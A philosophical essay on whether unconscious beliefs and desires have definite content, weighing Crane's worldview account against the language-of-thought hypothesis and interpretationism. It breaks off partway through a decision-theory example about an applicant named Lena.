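# How definite is unconscious content? Interpretation and the attribution of beliefs, desires and representations

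## What does it mean to say that an unconscious state has a content?

People explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires, sometimes including ones the person is not aware of having. Psychoanalysts attribute unconscious wishes to people, and psychologists and neuroscientists similarly attribute content to the processes behind perception and action. These reports are usually ordinary, fairly precise sentences, such as "he thinks his father was right" or "she wants to leave him but does not know it". Philosophers disagree about what such a sentence describes. Some think that the belief or desire was there all along, as definite as the words but unconscious. Others think that the person's mind is less definite than the words, and that whoever reports it adds the precision.

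Ana's sister says that Ana wants to leave her husband, and she has evidence. Ana has opened a bank account in her own name and tells herself it was for the interest rate. She has asked a divorced colleague what he pays in rent. Her mood lifts when her husband travels. But when friends ask about the marriage, she says, sincerely, that it is going well, and last spring she turned down a job in another city because he could not have come with her.

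The sister's sentence might be true because Ana has a hidden desire whose object is exactly that she leave him, and this desire produces the bank account and the good moods. Or it might be true only because of the untidy collection of things Ana does and feels, and would do and feel in other circumstances, with no single item in her corresponding to the words "leave him". The difference matters when someone asks whether she wants a divorce, a year apart, or for him to be the one who goes. If she has a hidden desire with an object of its own, each of these questions should have an answer, even if nobody ever learns it. Otherwise, some of them may have none.

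Tim Crane and Katalin Farkas (2022) discuss a milder case in *Mental fact and mental fiction*. Maja, a doctor, has been browsing job offers in another country and has attributed this to idle curiosity. Then two friends ask whether she would ever like to move, and after some thought she realises that she would. Nearly everyone will grant that something in Maja explains the browsing. The dispute is over whether, before her friends asked, it was already a desire to live abroad.

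### Contents, propositions and attitudes

Beliefs and desires are about things, a property philosophers call intentionality (intending is only one instance of it). The content of a state is the way it represents the world as being (Crane 2017, *The Unity of Unconsciousness*). This definition suits beliefs best and needs a small adjustment for desires. *Propositional Attitudes*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes the adjustment using "direction of fit": a belief is true if the world is as the person believes it to be, and a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the person wants it to be. So the content of Ana's desire, if she has it, is the situation that would satisfy it.

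A proposition is something true or false that a sentence expresses. Galileo believed that the earth moves and would have said so in Italian. An English speaker who agrees with him uses different words but believes the same proposition. A propositional attitude is a state, such as believing, hoping or wanting, that we report with a "that" clause or a phrase we can turn into one. For example, "Ana wants to leave him" becomes "Ana wants it to be the case that she leaves him". If her sister fears that Ana will leave him and her mother hopes that she will, the three have different attitudes to the same proposition.

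Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, who did most to bring the topic into modern philosophy, treated an attitude as a relation between a person and a proposition. On their account, a proposition has its truth conditions necessarily. The proposition that the earth moves could not have had different truth conditions, whichever sentence people use to express it. Anyone who uses a proposition to report a state of mind therefore specifies a definite condition on the world, whether or not anything in the person's mind is equally definite. (Words like "leave" are vague, so the condition has unclear boundaries, but it is still a specific condition.) Beliefs and desires have contents, since they are about things. The further claim that each of those contents is a proposition is a theory, and Crane rejects it for unconscious states.

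The word "unconscious" also covers quite different kinds of things. Crane and Farkas begin with conscious episodes, which are events in the stream of consciousness, such as a pain, a daydream or the thought that the milk has gone off. A standing state is a belief, desire or intention that a person keeps while asleep or thinking of something else. Maja still believes that her name is Maja when she is asleep. An unconscious process is an event that handles information without awareness, such as the early stages of vision. Nobody can be aware of a standing state in the way they are aware of a headache. People notice its effects, including thoughts that express it, and for this reason Crane and Farkas consider the existence of standing states "more of a speculation" than that of conscious episodes.

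Many philosophers speak of conscious beliefs, meaning episodes in which someone consciously endorses a proposition. Crane calls such an episode a "thought" and reserves "belief" for the standing state, so for him all beliefs are unconscious, even mundane ones such as a person's belief about their own name. The difference is mostly one of terminology, but it means that his thesis covers far more than secret wishes. A standing state can also be active while its owner is unaware of it. Freud (1912), in *A note on the unconscious in psycho-analysis*, used post-hypnotic suggestion to show this. A physician gives a hypnotised person an order, and the person later carries it out. The idea of the action comes into the person's mind, but the idea of the physician's order does not. The order must still be having an effect, since the action is what the physician ordered. Freud concluded that an idea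 can be active and unconscious at the same time.

### The standard view, Leibniz and Freud

According to Crane, most philosophers of mind now assume that conscious and unconscious states have the same kind of content. A belief has a proposition as its content whether it is conscious or unconscious. Something further makes a belief conscious, perhaps a felt quality or a higher-order representation (roughly, a state that represents the first state). Raamy Majeed, in *The Relationship Between Conscious and Unconscious Intentionality*, adds that on this view the contents of both kinds of state are determinate. The view is appealing because it lets us take Ana at face value when she one day says to herself "I want to leave him". On this view, she is now thinking about the very thing she already wanted unconsciously.

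The standard view faces a problem even before the question of determinacy arises. Representationalists hold that what an experience is like for the person who has it is identical with its representational content. Crane reports an objection from David Chalmers that if a conscious and an unconscious belief share all their content, and what the conscious one is like is nothing more than that content, then nothing explains the difference between them. Michael Tye, a representationalist, replies that conscious states have a special type of content, which is abstract, nonconceptual and poised to guide action. Crane doubts that this helps, because he sees no reason why an unconscious state could not have that type of content too. Someone who is not a representationalist can ignore the problem, so it counts more against combining the standard view with representationalism than against the standard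 view itself.

The standard view has an ancestor in Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz's *New Essays on Human Understanding* (1704). Leibniz held that at every moment we have countless perceptions too small, too numerous or too unvarying for us to notice. His favourite example is the roar of the sea, which consists of the noises of individual waves. Someone on the shore hears the roar but could not pick out the noise of a single wave. He argues that each wave must still affect the hearer a little, since a hundred thousand waves would have no effect if each had none. He adds that a person who lives beside a mill stops attending to it, and that we can sometimes recall a noise we failed to notice a moment earlier when someone points it out.

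Leibniz's argument from the waves shows that each wavelet affects the ear, but not that each also produces a perception, however faint. For that further step he relies on his doctrine that every event in the body has a counterpart in the soul. He holds that nature makes no leaps, so noticeable perceptions grow by degrees out of unnoticeable ones and differ from them in strength and distinctness, not in kind. On this account, much of the confusion lies in conscious perception. The roar of the waves is vivid as a whole but confused as to its parts, because hearing it runs together many small perceptions. The account therefore does not support the view that conscious perceptions are more definite than unconscious ones.

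Present-day philosophers need not follow him in building conscious states out of unconscious ones, but they share his assumption, Crane says, that the two are alike in kind. Crane's example of the opposite assumption is Freud, for whom the repressed unconscious is a system with rules of its own. Freud's 1915 list of its features, which the Encyclopedia.com entry *Unconscious, The* quotes, includes timelessness (the passage of time neither alters nor orders its processes) and exemption from mutual contradiction. Crane describes his own position as broadly Freudian in this respect.

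Crane's view is less close to Freud's than it sounds. In the same 1915 paper, Freud distinguished repressed processes from acts that are "merely latent" and otherwise no different from conscious ones, in a passage quoted in LacanOnline's *Reading 'The Unconscious'* (2010). Smith (1999), in *Characteristics of unconscious thinking*, finds several uses of "unconscious" in Freud, only one of which carries the special irrational features. Maja's belief about her name would count as latent, and Freud agreed with the standard view about latent states. Crane extends a difference in kind that Freud reserved for repressed states to everyday beliefs. Unconscious states could also follow odd rules and still be definite. A mind exempt from contradiction could hold two definite wishes that exclude each other, one to leave and one to stay, and feel no pressure to give up either. Crane takes from Freud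 the general idea that unconscious states may differ in kind from conscious ones, but the claim that they differ by being less definite is Crane's own and needs separate support.

### Four things that "indeterminate" can mean

Someone who says that it is indeterminate what Ana wants may mean any of four things, some of which are compatible with the standard view.

The content may simply be hard to know. Ana has a definite number of hairs on her head, though nobody will ever count them. Her desire might likewise be fixed in every detail but hidden. In that case, we could infer nothing about the desire itself from our ignorance of its content, or from hers.

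The content may also be definite without being explicit. Ana believes that her front door is shorter than the Eiffel Tower. She has never considered the matter, and she is unlikely to have kept a separate record of it since she first saw the tower. Yet if someone asks, she answers at once, and nothing about the belief is unclear. Linguistic competence may be another example. If speakers know the grammar of their language, which many philosophers dispute, they know rules that linguists struggle to write down, but this difficulty does not suggest that the rules are indefinite.

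Partial fit is a different case, illustrated by an example from William Child's *Causality, interpretation, and the mind* (1994), which Majeed quotes. A child who is learning the word "sister" knows that it applies to her own sisters but has not yet realised that a girl can be a sister without being hers. Does she believe that Katy, who is one of them, is her sister? Answering "yes" credits her with an idea she only half has, since being a sister partly means standing in a relation that holds in other families too. Answering "no" leaves it puzzling that she picks out the right girls and uses the right word for them. We can say exactly what she does and does not grasp, but not in a short report of the form "she believes that p". It takes a longer description, which no longer names one proposition that she believes.

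Rival fit arises where two complete reports account equally well for everything a person does and says, and nothing makes one of them correct. Suppose Omar buys insurance before every trip. On one report, he puts the chance of an accident at 2 per cent and counts the loss as 5,000 euros. On another, he puts the chance at 1 per cent and counts the loss as 10,000 euros. His expected loss is 100 euros on both reports (0.02 × 5,000 = 0.01 × 10,000), so he pays a premium of 80 euros either way. Other choices would normally distinguish the two reports. If we offered him a bet that pays out if he has an accident, he should pay more for it if he thinks an accident is more likely. But if, on the second report, money would also be worth about twice as much to him after an accident, he would pay the same for the bet on both reports. A belief and a desire produce a choice together, as Majeed explains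 in setting out this kind of indeterminacy, so a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

A tie of this sort is rival fit only if no hidden fact breaks it, and that premise requires an argument. Somebody can insist that Omar has one particular degree of confidence, realised somewhere in his head, which his choices fail to reveal. His degree of confidence would then just be hard to know. More careful wording would not remove rival fit, although it does remove the unclarity in the case of the child and her sisters. Nimtz (2005) similarly notes that philosophers who think the reference of words is indeterminate think it would remain so even if we set vagueness and ambiguity aside.

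Crane's readers disagree about which of these he means, and the difference matters. Majeed takes him to be concerned mainly with rival fit. But Crane's own explanation points, at least in part, toward partial fit. He says that when it is indeterminate whether someone believes something, the reason is that there are too many psychological facts, not that there are none.

### Two claims

Crane makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. The imposition claim is that when we attribute an unconscious belief or desire by means of a proposition, we add order that the state did not have. For Crane, the sentence we use to attribute the state picks out one aspect of a person's whole unconscious representation of the world, which he calls the worldview, and need not match any separate state within it. The comparison claim is that conscious thoughts have more order than unconscious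 states, independently of how anyone interprets either.

Majeed shows how someone could accept the imposition claim and doubt the comparison claim. He is sympathetic to the idea that attributed propositions can mask something less determinate, and he argues that if this is true of beliefs, it is probably true of conscious thoughts too. Someone could also accept the comparison claim and doubt the imposition claim. Suppose Ana's unconscious desire is definitely for her life at home to change, and for nothing more, while her conscious daydreams feature a particular flat on a particular street. If her sister said "she wants things at home to change", she would add no order to the desire, yet Ana's conscious thoughts would still be richer in detail.

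That last case also shows that the comparison claim is ambiguous. Crane calls conscious content "more specific, more determinate, more individuated" than the content of the worldview, but these are different properties. Ana's desire for change is less specific than her daydream, but it is not indeterminate in any of the four senses. Evidence that conscious thoughts contain more detail would therefore not show that unconscious content is less determinate.

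## Why think that beliefs are less definite than the sentences that report them?

Crane's argument for the imposition claim, in *The Unity of Unconsciousness*, starts from what he calls the textbook picture of belief. On this picture, a person is in a separate state for each proposition she believes. Two people who believe that Princip assassinated the Archduke are each in a state with that content, as well as a great many other states with other contents. Crane accepts that ordinary reports of belief are often true, but he doubts that separate states make them true, and he collects cases that the textbook picture handles badly.

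### How many beliefs does a person have?

Crane gives a reason to doubt the textbook picture of beliefs as separate states that differ by their contents. If the picture is right, he argues, it makes sense to ask how many beliefs a person has, because we can in principle count things that we can tell apart. But any exact answer, such as 1,758,876, sounds absurd. Unlike with the hairs on a head, there seems to be no exact number of beliefs to find.

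The usual reply is that a person has a limited stock of core beliefs, from which her other beliefs derive. Ana's belief that her front door is shorter than the Eiffel Tower would be derived, so nobody would need to count it. Crane answers that philosophers have not produced even a rough test for telling core beliefs from derived ones. A core belief cannot just be one that comes to mind easily. Anyone who considers whether some houses are bigger than others knows at once that she believes that some are, though this belief plainly follows from other things she believes. Whether a person could put the belief into words is not a good test either. Crane borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a child reels off sums in a way that shows she has caught on to the commutativity of addition (3 + 5 is the same as 5 + 3), though she could not state the principle. It is unclear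 whether the principle is among her beliefs at all, let alone a core one.

This argument is weaker than it looks, partly because many ordinary things have no exact number. Nobody can say exactly how many hills there are in Wales, since no sharp line separates a hill from a bump on the side of another hill. Wales still has hills, and many of them are clearly separate. A defender of the textbook picture can say the same about beliefs.

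The question might also have an answer, which is that a person has infinitely many beliefs. Anyone who understands whole numbers believes that 1 is less than 2, that 1 is less than 3, and so on without end. These beliefs differ in content, as the textbook picture requires. But a finite head cannot hold infinitely many separately stored states. So Crane is right that there cannot be a stored item for every true report of belief, but his opponents distinguished core from derived beliefs so that they could accept this.

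The counting argument also applies to conscious thoughts. "How many thoughts did you have on the way to work?" is about as silly a question as Crane's. If the silliness of his question shows that beliefs are not separate states, the silliness of this one should show the same about conscious thoughts. Yet Crane holds that conscious contents are *more* individuated than unconscious ones. He could reply that he claims only a difference of degree, but the counting argument does not help him establish that difference.

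The lack of a definite number of beliefs does not make any particular content indefinite. Suppose Ana believes that there are milk and eggs in the fridge. It may be unclear whether she has one belief, two or three, but it is clear what must be in the fridge for her to be right.

### Three people on a bridge and a dog under a tree

Crane's next case concerns belief reports that apply to several people at once. Alice, Bert and Carol stand on Westminster Bridge looking at the Houses of Parliament. Alice is an expert on the British constitution. Bert, who grew up in the United States, regularly uses "British" to mean "English" and thinks the British Parliament is the English Parliament. Carol does not distinguish between parliament and government. All three believe that this is the British Parliament, yet they would draw very different conclusions from it. On the textbook picture, they are in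 the same kind of state because they believe the same proposition. Crane asks how this can be so if they understand Parliament, Britain and government so differently.

The case as it stands shows less than Crane needs. Two white pawns on the same square in two different games are the same kind of piece, although what each can do next depends on the pieces around it. Likewise, Alice and Carol could share a belief but draw different inferences from it because their other beliefs differ. Crane accepts the functionalist point that a belief's effects depend on the other states it combines with, so a difference in inferences alone is not a problem for the textbook picture.

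This becomes a problem if a belief gets its content partly from its connections to other beliefs. Crane (2015) acknowledges in *The Mental States of Persons and their Brains* that philosophers disagree about this. Some hold that beliefs have their contents because of the inferences people draw from them, and others hold that people draw the inferences because of the contents. On the first view, Alice and Carol cannot have beliefs with exactly the same content, so we need to explain how one report can be true of both. The second view is compatible with the textbook picture. Crane mentions replies of this sort, including the suggestion that the actual building and institution fix the content, whatever the three people have in mind. He says that all the replies have problems but does not explain what they are.

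Bert is the most useful of the three. If he says "this is the British Parliament" but means English by "British", it is not obvious that he has expressed the belief the report attributes to him. Whether we interpret his words by other speakers' usage or by his own, the short report leaves out something we would need to know to predict what he will say about Scotland. The report only partly fits his belief, as with the child who half understands "sister".

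The difference between a belief and the sentence that reports it is easier to see in animals, which have no words. Crane borrows an example from Norman Malcolm, in which a dog chases a cat up a tree and stands barking underneath. Most people would agree that the dog believes that the cat went up the tree. But our beliefs about trees are connected to beliefs about living things, such as that they grow and reproduce, and the dog has none of these. Crane thinks the report is literally true, and that it can be true without the dog thinking of the tree as a tree in our sense. A psychologist with other purposes could describe the same part of the dog's outlook in more theoretical terms.

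Crane makes a similar point about vervet monkeys, which give alarm calls when they see predators. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth wrote that the leopard alarm is, for the monkey, "only as precise as it needs to be". Crane replies that the theorist decides how precise to be. A theorist might give a call the content "predator X or predator Y", but this means only that either predator provokes the call, not that the monkey has settled on a cautious message.

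The dog example shows that we use our own concepts to report states that do not contain them. It is less clear that the dog's state is indefinite, because a sentence can match a state poorly without being more definite than it. Suppose the dog sorts things into those that cats can climb and those that they cannot, and treats trees, fences and telegraph poles alike. Then its belief is roughly that the cat went up this climbable thing. That is less specific than "tree" in one respect, since it also covers poles, but we could find out by experiment exactly what it covers. The dog may even represent things that our sentence omits, such as where on the trunk the smell of cat is strongest.

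### Does Sam believe in his son's paintings?

Crane's best case for indefiniteness is Sam, an art critic whom Dennett invented. Sam praises, buys and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Love may have blinded him into thinking they are good, or he may know better and be pretending out of loyalty. Dennett imagines a "neurocryptographer" who can read the symbols in Sam's brain and finds that Sam's last judgement before he dies is that he fathered a great artist. Dennett says that even this would not settle whether Sam believed the paintings were good, because the deathbed judgement could be self-deception.

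Crane adds a test in which Sam has to nominate the ten best artists of the rising generation for a major prize. Nobody will ever find out whom he chose, and the prize would greatly help his son's career. Sam leaves his son off the list. He may not really think his son is a great artist, or he may think so but be too scrupulous to promote his own son in secret. Crane concludes that there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether Sam believes his son is a great artist. Sam has many dispositions concerning his son, some of which conflict, and there may be no single sentence that captures them.

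But a philosopher who prefers definite states can describe Sam in several ways, one of which uses degrees of confidence. Sam might be 60 per cent confident that the paintings are good and 10 per cent confident that his son is among the ten best artists of his generation. He would then buy the paintings and leave his son off the list, and his opinions would not be confused. The question "does he believe that his son is a great artist?" would have no clear answer, but only because "great" falls between "good" and "one of the ten best", and "believe" does not specify how much confidence is enough.

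We can change the story to rule this out. Suppose someone offers Sam private bets on whether independent critics would call the paintings good. In his son's studio, he would bet at odds that imply 80 per cent confidence, but at his desk, after a day of looking at other people's work, only at odds that imply 30 per cent. The proposition is the same in both places, so no single degree of confidence fits him. His confidence may change as he walks from one room to the other, but then it is hard to say what his standing opinion is when he is asleep, other than that it would be 80 per cent in the studio and 30 per cent at his desk.

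Alternatively, Sam may have two definite and contradictory beliefs, one active in the studio and the other at his desk. Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, mention philosophers who use this kind of "fragmentation" to explain mismatches between what people say and what they do. This explanation fits the bets well. Each belief would match a simple sentence exactly, and the trouble would come from trying to report both beliefs in a single sentence.

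Eric Schwitzgebel's view is closer to Crane's. He says that to believe something is to match, closely enough, a stereotype made up of dispositions to act, speak, think and feel in certain ways. "Believes that p" is a vague predicate, and people like Sam are borderline cases. On this view, once we have described all of someone's dispositions, there is no further fact about what he believes. The view also covers Crane's other cases. Alice, Bert and Carol each match the stereotype well enough for the report to be true of them, and the dog matches part of it. We don't need to count beliefs, since a stereotype is not an item stored in anyone's head. So the examples alone count only against the view that there is a separate state behind every true report, and do not favour Crane's theory over Schwitzgebel's.

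Schwitzgebel's account also shows how easily we can mistake where the indefiniteness lies. A man with thinning hair may be a borderline case of baldness even though he has an exact number of hairs, because the word "bald" is imprecise. In the same way, each of Sam's dispositions could be fully definite (he would take the bet in the studio and would not take it at his desk) while "believes" is too crude a word for the pattern they form. Crane wants to make a stronger claim, writing that complexity and confusion "can go right to the bottom of our worldview". But complexity is different from indefiniteness, and Sam's case gives us plenty of complexity without clearly giving us indefiniteness.

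Crane sometimes claims only that beliefs are complex. In the 2015 paper, he says that there is a fact of the matter about what a person believes, but that it is often very complex. He considers the reply that a very long sentence could capture it, and answers "maybe", adding that the suggestion is practically worthless. It may well be worthless for everyday purposes, but if a long enough sentence could capture the belief, then the belief was definite and the short report just didn't capture all of it.

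### The worldview and its models

Richard Wollheim wrote that beliefs exist to give a creature a picture of the world it lives in. Crane takes a person's whole picture, or worldview, as his basic unit. It includes all the dispositions associated with what the person believes. The worldview is a network of causal connections, like the one functionalists describe, except that Crane does not label particular points in it as particular beliefs. When we say that Alice believes that this is the British Parliament, we use a proposition to draw attention to one aspect of the network.

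He explains this use of propositions with the idea of a scientific model. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, using something familiar to show the structure of something unfamiliar. Scientists use frictionless planes and equations for ideal populations in much the same way. Such a model is simpler than the system it represents and may misdescribe parts of it.

When we attribute beliefs, we rely on the familiar logic of propositions. We know that if Scotland should be an independent country, then some countries should be independent. So when we attribute the first belief to someone, we expect her to have the second as well. If we find that she does not draw the conclusion, we revise the attribution or add to it. The proposition is useful because it lets us apply what we already know about logical relations to a person whose dispositions we know only in part. People do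 not believe everything that follows from what they believe, and Crane counts the expectation that they will do so in particular cases as an idealisation, like leaving out friction in a physical model. He borrows Robert Cummins's comparison that attributing a belief is a bit like attributing a point of view to an editorial. The attribution can be right even if no sentence in the editorial states that point of view.

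Crane thinks this account also removes the need to choose between rival theories of what propositions are. Suppose Dora believes that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* but has never heard that Twain was Samuel Clemens. On the Russellian theory, a proposition consists of objects and their properties. Twain and Clemens are the same man, so the proposition that Twain wrote the book is the proposition that Clemens wrote it. Fregeans hold that propositions consist of ways of thinking about objects. Since Dora could think of the man in one way and not the other, they count two propositions.

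A third theory identifies a proposition with the set of possible worlds (complete ways that things could have been) in which it is true. This makes entailment easy to define, since *p* entails *q* if every world in the set for *p* is also in the set for *q*. However, necessary truths are true in every possible world, so the theory makes them all the same proposition. Anyone who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 would then believe every theorem of mathematics.

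Many philosophers would reject the third theory for that reason. Crane instead calls each kind of proposition a partial model. A Russellian proposition shows which object Dora's belief is about, a Fregean one shows how she thinks of it, and sets of worlds are convenient for working out what follows from what. He quotes Ian Rumfitt, who also thinks that different kinds of proposition may suit different theoretical purposes. Rumfitt adds that ordinary reports do not relate people to either Fregean or Russellian propositions. Crane accepts that reports do this, if "relate" means only that we are using the proposition as a model.

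This is a sensible way to treat the dispute about propositions, but it does not show that beliefs are indefinite. We relate a rod to the number 2 when we say that it is two metres long, and to a different number when we measure it in feet. Neither number is inside the rod, but its length is still definite. A belief could likewise be fully definite and still allow several kinds of abstract object to represent it. The account of models is therefore compatible with Crane's view of the unconscious and explains how true reports could simplify, but the evidence that they do has to come from cases like Sam and Bert.

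The comparison with the atom also has a weak point, because it is hard to tell how much a propositional model of the worldview leaves out until we can describe the worldview without propositions. Physicists know where the solar system model misleads because they can describe atoms in other terms and say, for example, that electrons do not travel along orbits as planets do. Crane's other terms for the worldview are dispositions, but he describes many of these by what a person is disposed to infer, which again uses propositions. He leaves open whether the worldview could be described in terms of the brain.

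Crane insists that there is a psychological reality to be modelled, just as there are atoms, and that belief reports are true when they pick out something in it, so his account doesn't make beliefs into useful fictions. He applies the same account to what neuroscientists say about the brain and to what people say about their own beliefs. He is less clear about whether incompatible models of the same person could both be right, given that a model is good or bad relative to a purpose.

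In their 2022 chapter, Crane and Farkas extend the idea of a worldview to cover more than beliefs. They describe Sally, who knows how dairy farms treat cows and is certain that cows can suffer. She cannot accept that a cow's life matters as a person's does, and she keeps buying milk and cheese for her children. Sometimes she picks a carton labelled as coming from well-treated animals, though she never looks into the details. She may believe that buying milk is wrong but like cheese too much to stop. She may not care much about animals, or she may believe both that buying milk is wrong and that it is "sort of OK". For Crane and Farkas, her dispositions need not divide neatly into beliefs and desires. When we call part of her outlook a belief and another part a preference, that division is part of our model of her, just as the proposition is.

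This goes further than Schwitzgebel, who places people on a scale between believing and not believing. It is also more plausible than the claim about content alone, because what Sally does depends on how much she cares as well as on what she thinks is true. But in the 2017 paper, the worldview counted as belief because its function was to represent the world as it is, and likes, habits and motives do not have that function. Crane and Farkas still call all of these dispositions "genuinely representational", and suggest that this may be because of their causal history "or for some other reason". That leaves open what gives the larger structure any content at all.

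### Is there a language of thought?

Jerry Fodor's theory of a language of thought would give the counting question a clear answer. Fodor proposed in 1975 that the mind works with symbols that combine into sentences, as words do. A core belief could then be a sentence that the brain stores and uses in the way characteristic of belief, and a person would have as many core beliefs as she had such sentences. Crane dismisses the theory quickly, writing in 2015 that "there is no reason to believe" in a language of thought and in 2017 that forty years of psychology and neuroscience had found nothing like one.

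That verdict now looks too strong. In *The best game in town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) collected evidence for sentence-like representations from several parts of cognitive science. They list six marks of these representations. A sentence-like representation has separate parts, and each part stays the same whatever role it plays ("John" is the same in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John"). It applies predicates to subjects and contains logical words such as "not" and "or". People can use it automatically in many kinds of inference, and it can represent a category such as *bottle* without representing any particular shape or colour. They claim that the six marks tend to occur together, which would be surprising if there were no language of thought, but not that every example must have all six.

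Some of the evidence comes from how people remember objects they have seen. Someone who has seen an open red book can forget whether it was open and still remember its colour, or the reverse. People also sometimes assign a feature of one object to another. Both errors make sense if the representation has separate parts, whereas if we remembered the book as a single picture, we would expect its features to fade together.

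Other experiments test logical reasoning. In one task, an experimenter hides a treat in one of two cups and another treat in one of a second pair, then shows that one of the four cups is empty. The other cup in that pair must contain a treat, whereas each cup in the other pair may or may not. Children of three and five can use this to choose the right cup, but children of two and a half cannot. An African grey parrot called Griffin chose the right cup on nearly every trial, where guessing would have succeeded a third of the time. The obvious explanation is that Griffin reasoned "A or B, not A, therefore B", which requires something that functions like "or" and "not".

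Adults seem to respond to logical form even when they are trying to ignore it. People asked to judge only whether "penguins fly" is believable take longer to reject it when it follows from the premises that all birds fly and that penguins are birds. The delay persists when they have to do another task at the same time, so deliberate reasoning is unlikely to be the cause.

In *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) answered several objections from commentators. Susan Carey argued that young children and baboons could handle the cups by imagining one possibility at a time, without any "or", which would explain why they often do no better than fifty-fifty. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues replied that the tasks put a heavy load on memory. In a simpler task they cited, three-year-olds choose between a machine that might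 produce the gumball they want and one that is certain to, and they choose correctly about 90 per cent of the time. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues agree that the debate is still open.

Thomas Griffiths and his co-authors objected that a model written in a sentence-like code may predict behaviour well even if nothing in the head has that structure, because neural networks can produce the same patterns of learning without it. Crane would say something similar, since he holds that propositions can model a system that contains no sentences. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accepted the general point but said that they rely mainly on experiments, not on the success of models. I think their best evidence is errors of memory. If an object's features can separate in memory and be swapped with those of another object, it is natural to suppose that the representation itself has separable parts, and that they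 are not just part of a theorist's description.

Two other pairs of commentators objected that the six marks are so loose that almost any representation would have some of them. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues replied that the evidence could have come out the other way. For instance, features in memory could have faded as a bundle, and then there would have been no case for separate parts. That reply seems right for visual memory. Joshua Hartshorne and his co-authors agreed that language-like representations are part of the best account, but thought that we cannot understand them apart from the mind's other formats. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues do not dispute that there are other formats, such as images and associations, and conclude that *many* of the mind's representations are sentence-like.

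So Crane can no longer rely on the claim that nobody has found anything like a language of thought. Still, most of this evidence is about representations that people use for a few moments, while they follow an object or work through a puzzle. We can't infer from it whether Sam's opinion of his son is a stored sentence. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues think the theory is also the best account of belief, partly because it explains how someone like Dora can believe a thing under one description and not under another. But this argument rests on the theory's explanatory power, and the studies of cups and visual memory do not support it directly.

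Even a stored sentence might not have a definite content. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues discuss the word "bottle", which means a container in "Mary smashed the bottle" and its contents in "Mary drank the bottle". One option they consider is that a single mental symbol leads to a place in memory where a person keeps various kinds of information, which settle the meaning on each occasion. Suppose Carol has such a symbol for Parliament, and it leads to a jumble of information about parliament and government. The sentence in her head would then have a definite structure and separate parts, but it might still be unclear which of the two institutions it was about.

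Sam's case would also remain a problem. According to Fodor, a sentence in the head counts as a belief, rather than a hope or a pretence, because of what it does there. If Sam's brain contains the sentence "my son is a great artist", which guides what he buys and says but doesn't affect how he votes in secret, then the sentence does only part of what a belief does. The neurocryptographer could read the sentence and still not know whether to call it a belief.

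## When two interpretations fit a person equally well, is either of them correct?

Two reports explained Omar's insurance equally well, and nothing he did counted against either. W. V. Quine, Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett all thought, for different reasons, that in some cases like this no evidence would favor one interpretation over the other, and that neither is uniquely correct.

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language using only what its speakers say and when they say it. They say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but "undetached part of a rabbit" fits the same occasions, because whenever a rabbit is present, so are its undetached parts. Pointing twice and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that helps only if the linguist already knows which of their words means "the same", and someone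 who prefers rabbit parts can translate that word as "belongs to the same animal as". Quine concluded that two translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still disagree with each other. Because he held that there is nothing more to meaning than these dispositions, he thought there was no fact about which manual was right.

Davidson applied a similar argument to beliefs. In one of his examples, a man sees a ketch sail by and admires the "yawl", though a yawl is a slightly different boat. He may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use "yawl" for boats that other people call ketches. His remark makes sense either way, as long as we adjust what we take him to believe to fit what we take him to mean. More evidence would rule out many combinations of belief and meaning, but Majeed explains that on Davidson's view several might remain. Davidson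 thought this was harmless, and compared it to giving a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

Dennett allowed for greater disagreement. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argued that a pattern is real if it lets someone describe the data more briefly than by listing every item, even if the description contains errors. One observer of a row of a hundred lamps might say that they alternate between on and off in blocks of ten, which is wrong about eight lamps. Another might use a longer rule that is wrong about only three. Both have found a real pattern, and which description is better depends on how much accuracy we would give up for brevity. Dennett thought that two interpretations of a person could differ in the same way, and could even attribute conflicting beliefs and make different predictions, without any deeper fact to settle which beliefs the person really had.

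### The missing premise

A tie in the evidence doesn't show that there is no fact about how confident Omar is, because he might have a definite degree of confidence that his choices don't reveal. For this reason, Majeed argues that Davidson and Dennett need interpretationism. Dennett wrote in 1987 that to believe something is just to be a system whose best, most predictive interpretation includes that belief. If so, nothing else about Omar could make one of two equally predictive interpretations correct.

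When no single interpretation of Omar is best, an interpretationist can naturally say that he believes whatever the best interpretations have in common. On both interpretations, he thinks an accident is possible but unlikely, so he does think that. They differ over whether he puts the chance at 1 or 2 per cent, so that question has no answer.

Interpretationists can conclude that there is no fact about which interpretation is correct. So can someone who thinks that believing is just having certain dispositions, if the dispositions of the person being interpreted don't settle the question. Both arguments rely on a claim about what belief consists in. Someone who rejects every such claim can hold that, whenever two interpretations fit equally well, one is correct and we don't know which.

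### Lena's job application

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory gives an exact example of a tie. In this theory, people have preferences between propositions. We ask which of two things a person would rather were true, and we work out how probable and how desirable each proposition is for her. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, uses the example of a swim with friends. The swimmer may or may not get cramp, so the desirability of the swim is an average of the desirabilities of a swim with cramp and a swim without it. The weights are the probabilities of cramp and no cramp, given that she swims. In general, if A divides into two possibilities, A1 and A2, that cannot both be true, then

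U(A) = [P(A1)U(A1) + P(A2)U(A2)] / P(A),

where P is probability and U is desirability.

Suppose Lena has applied for a job, and there are four ways things could turn out. For simplicity, we treat each as a single possible world. The table gives two interpretations of her. The first uses P and U, and the second uses P′ and U′, where P′ = P(0.5U + 1) and U′ = U/(0.5U + 1).

| Outcome | P | U | P′ | U′ |
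|---|---|---|---|---|
| She gets a permanent post | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| She gets a temporary post | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |
| She gets no offer | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.67 |
| She gets no offer and loses her present job | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |

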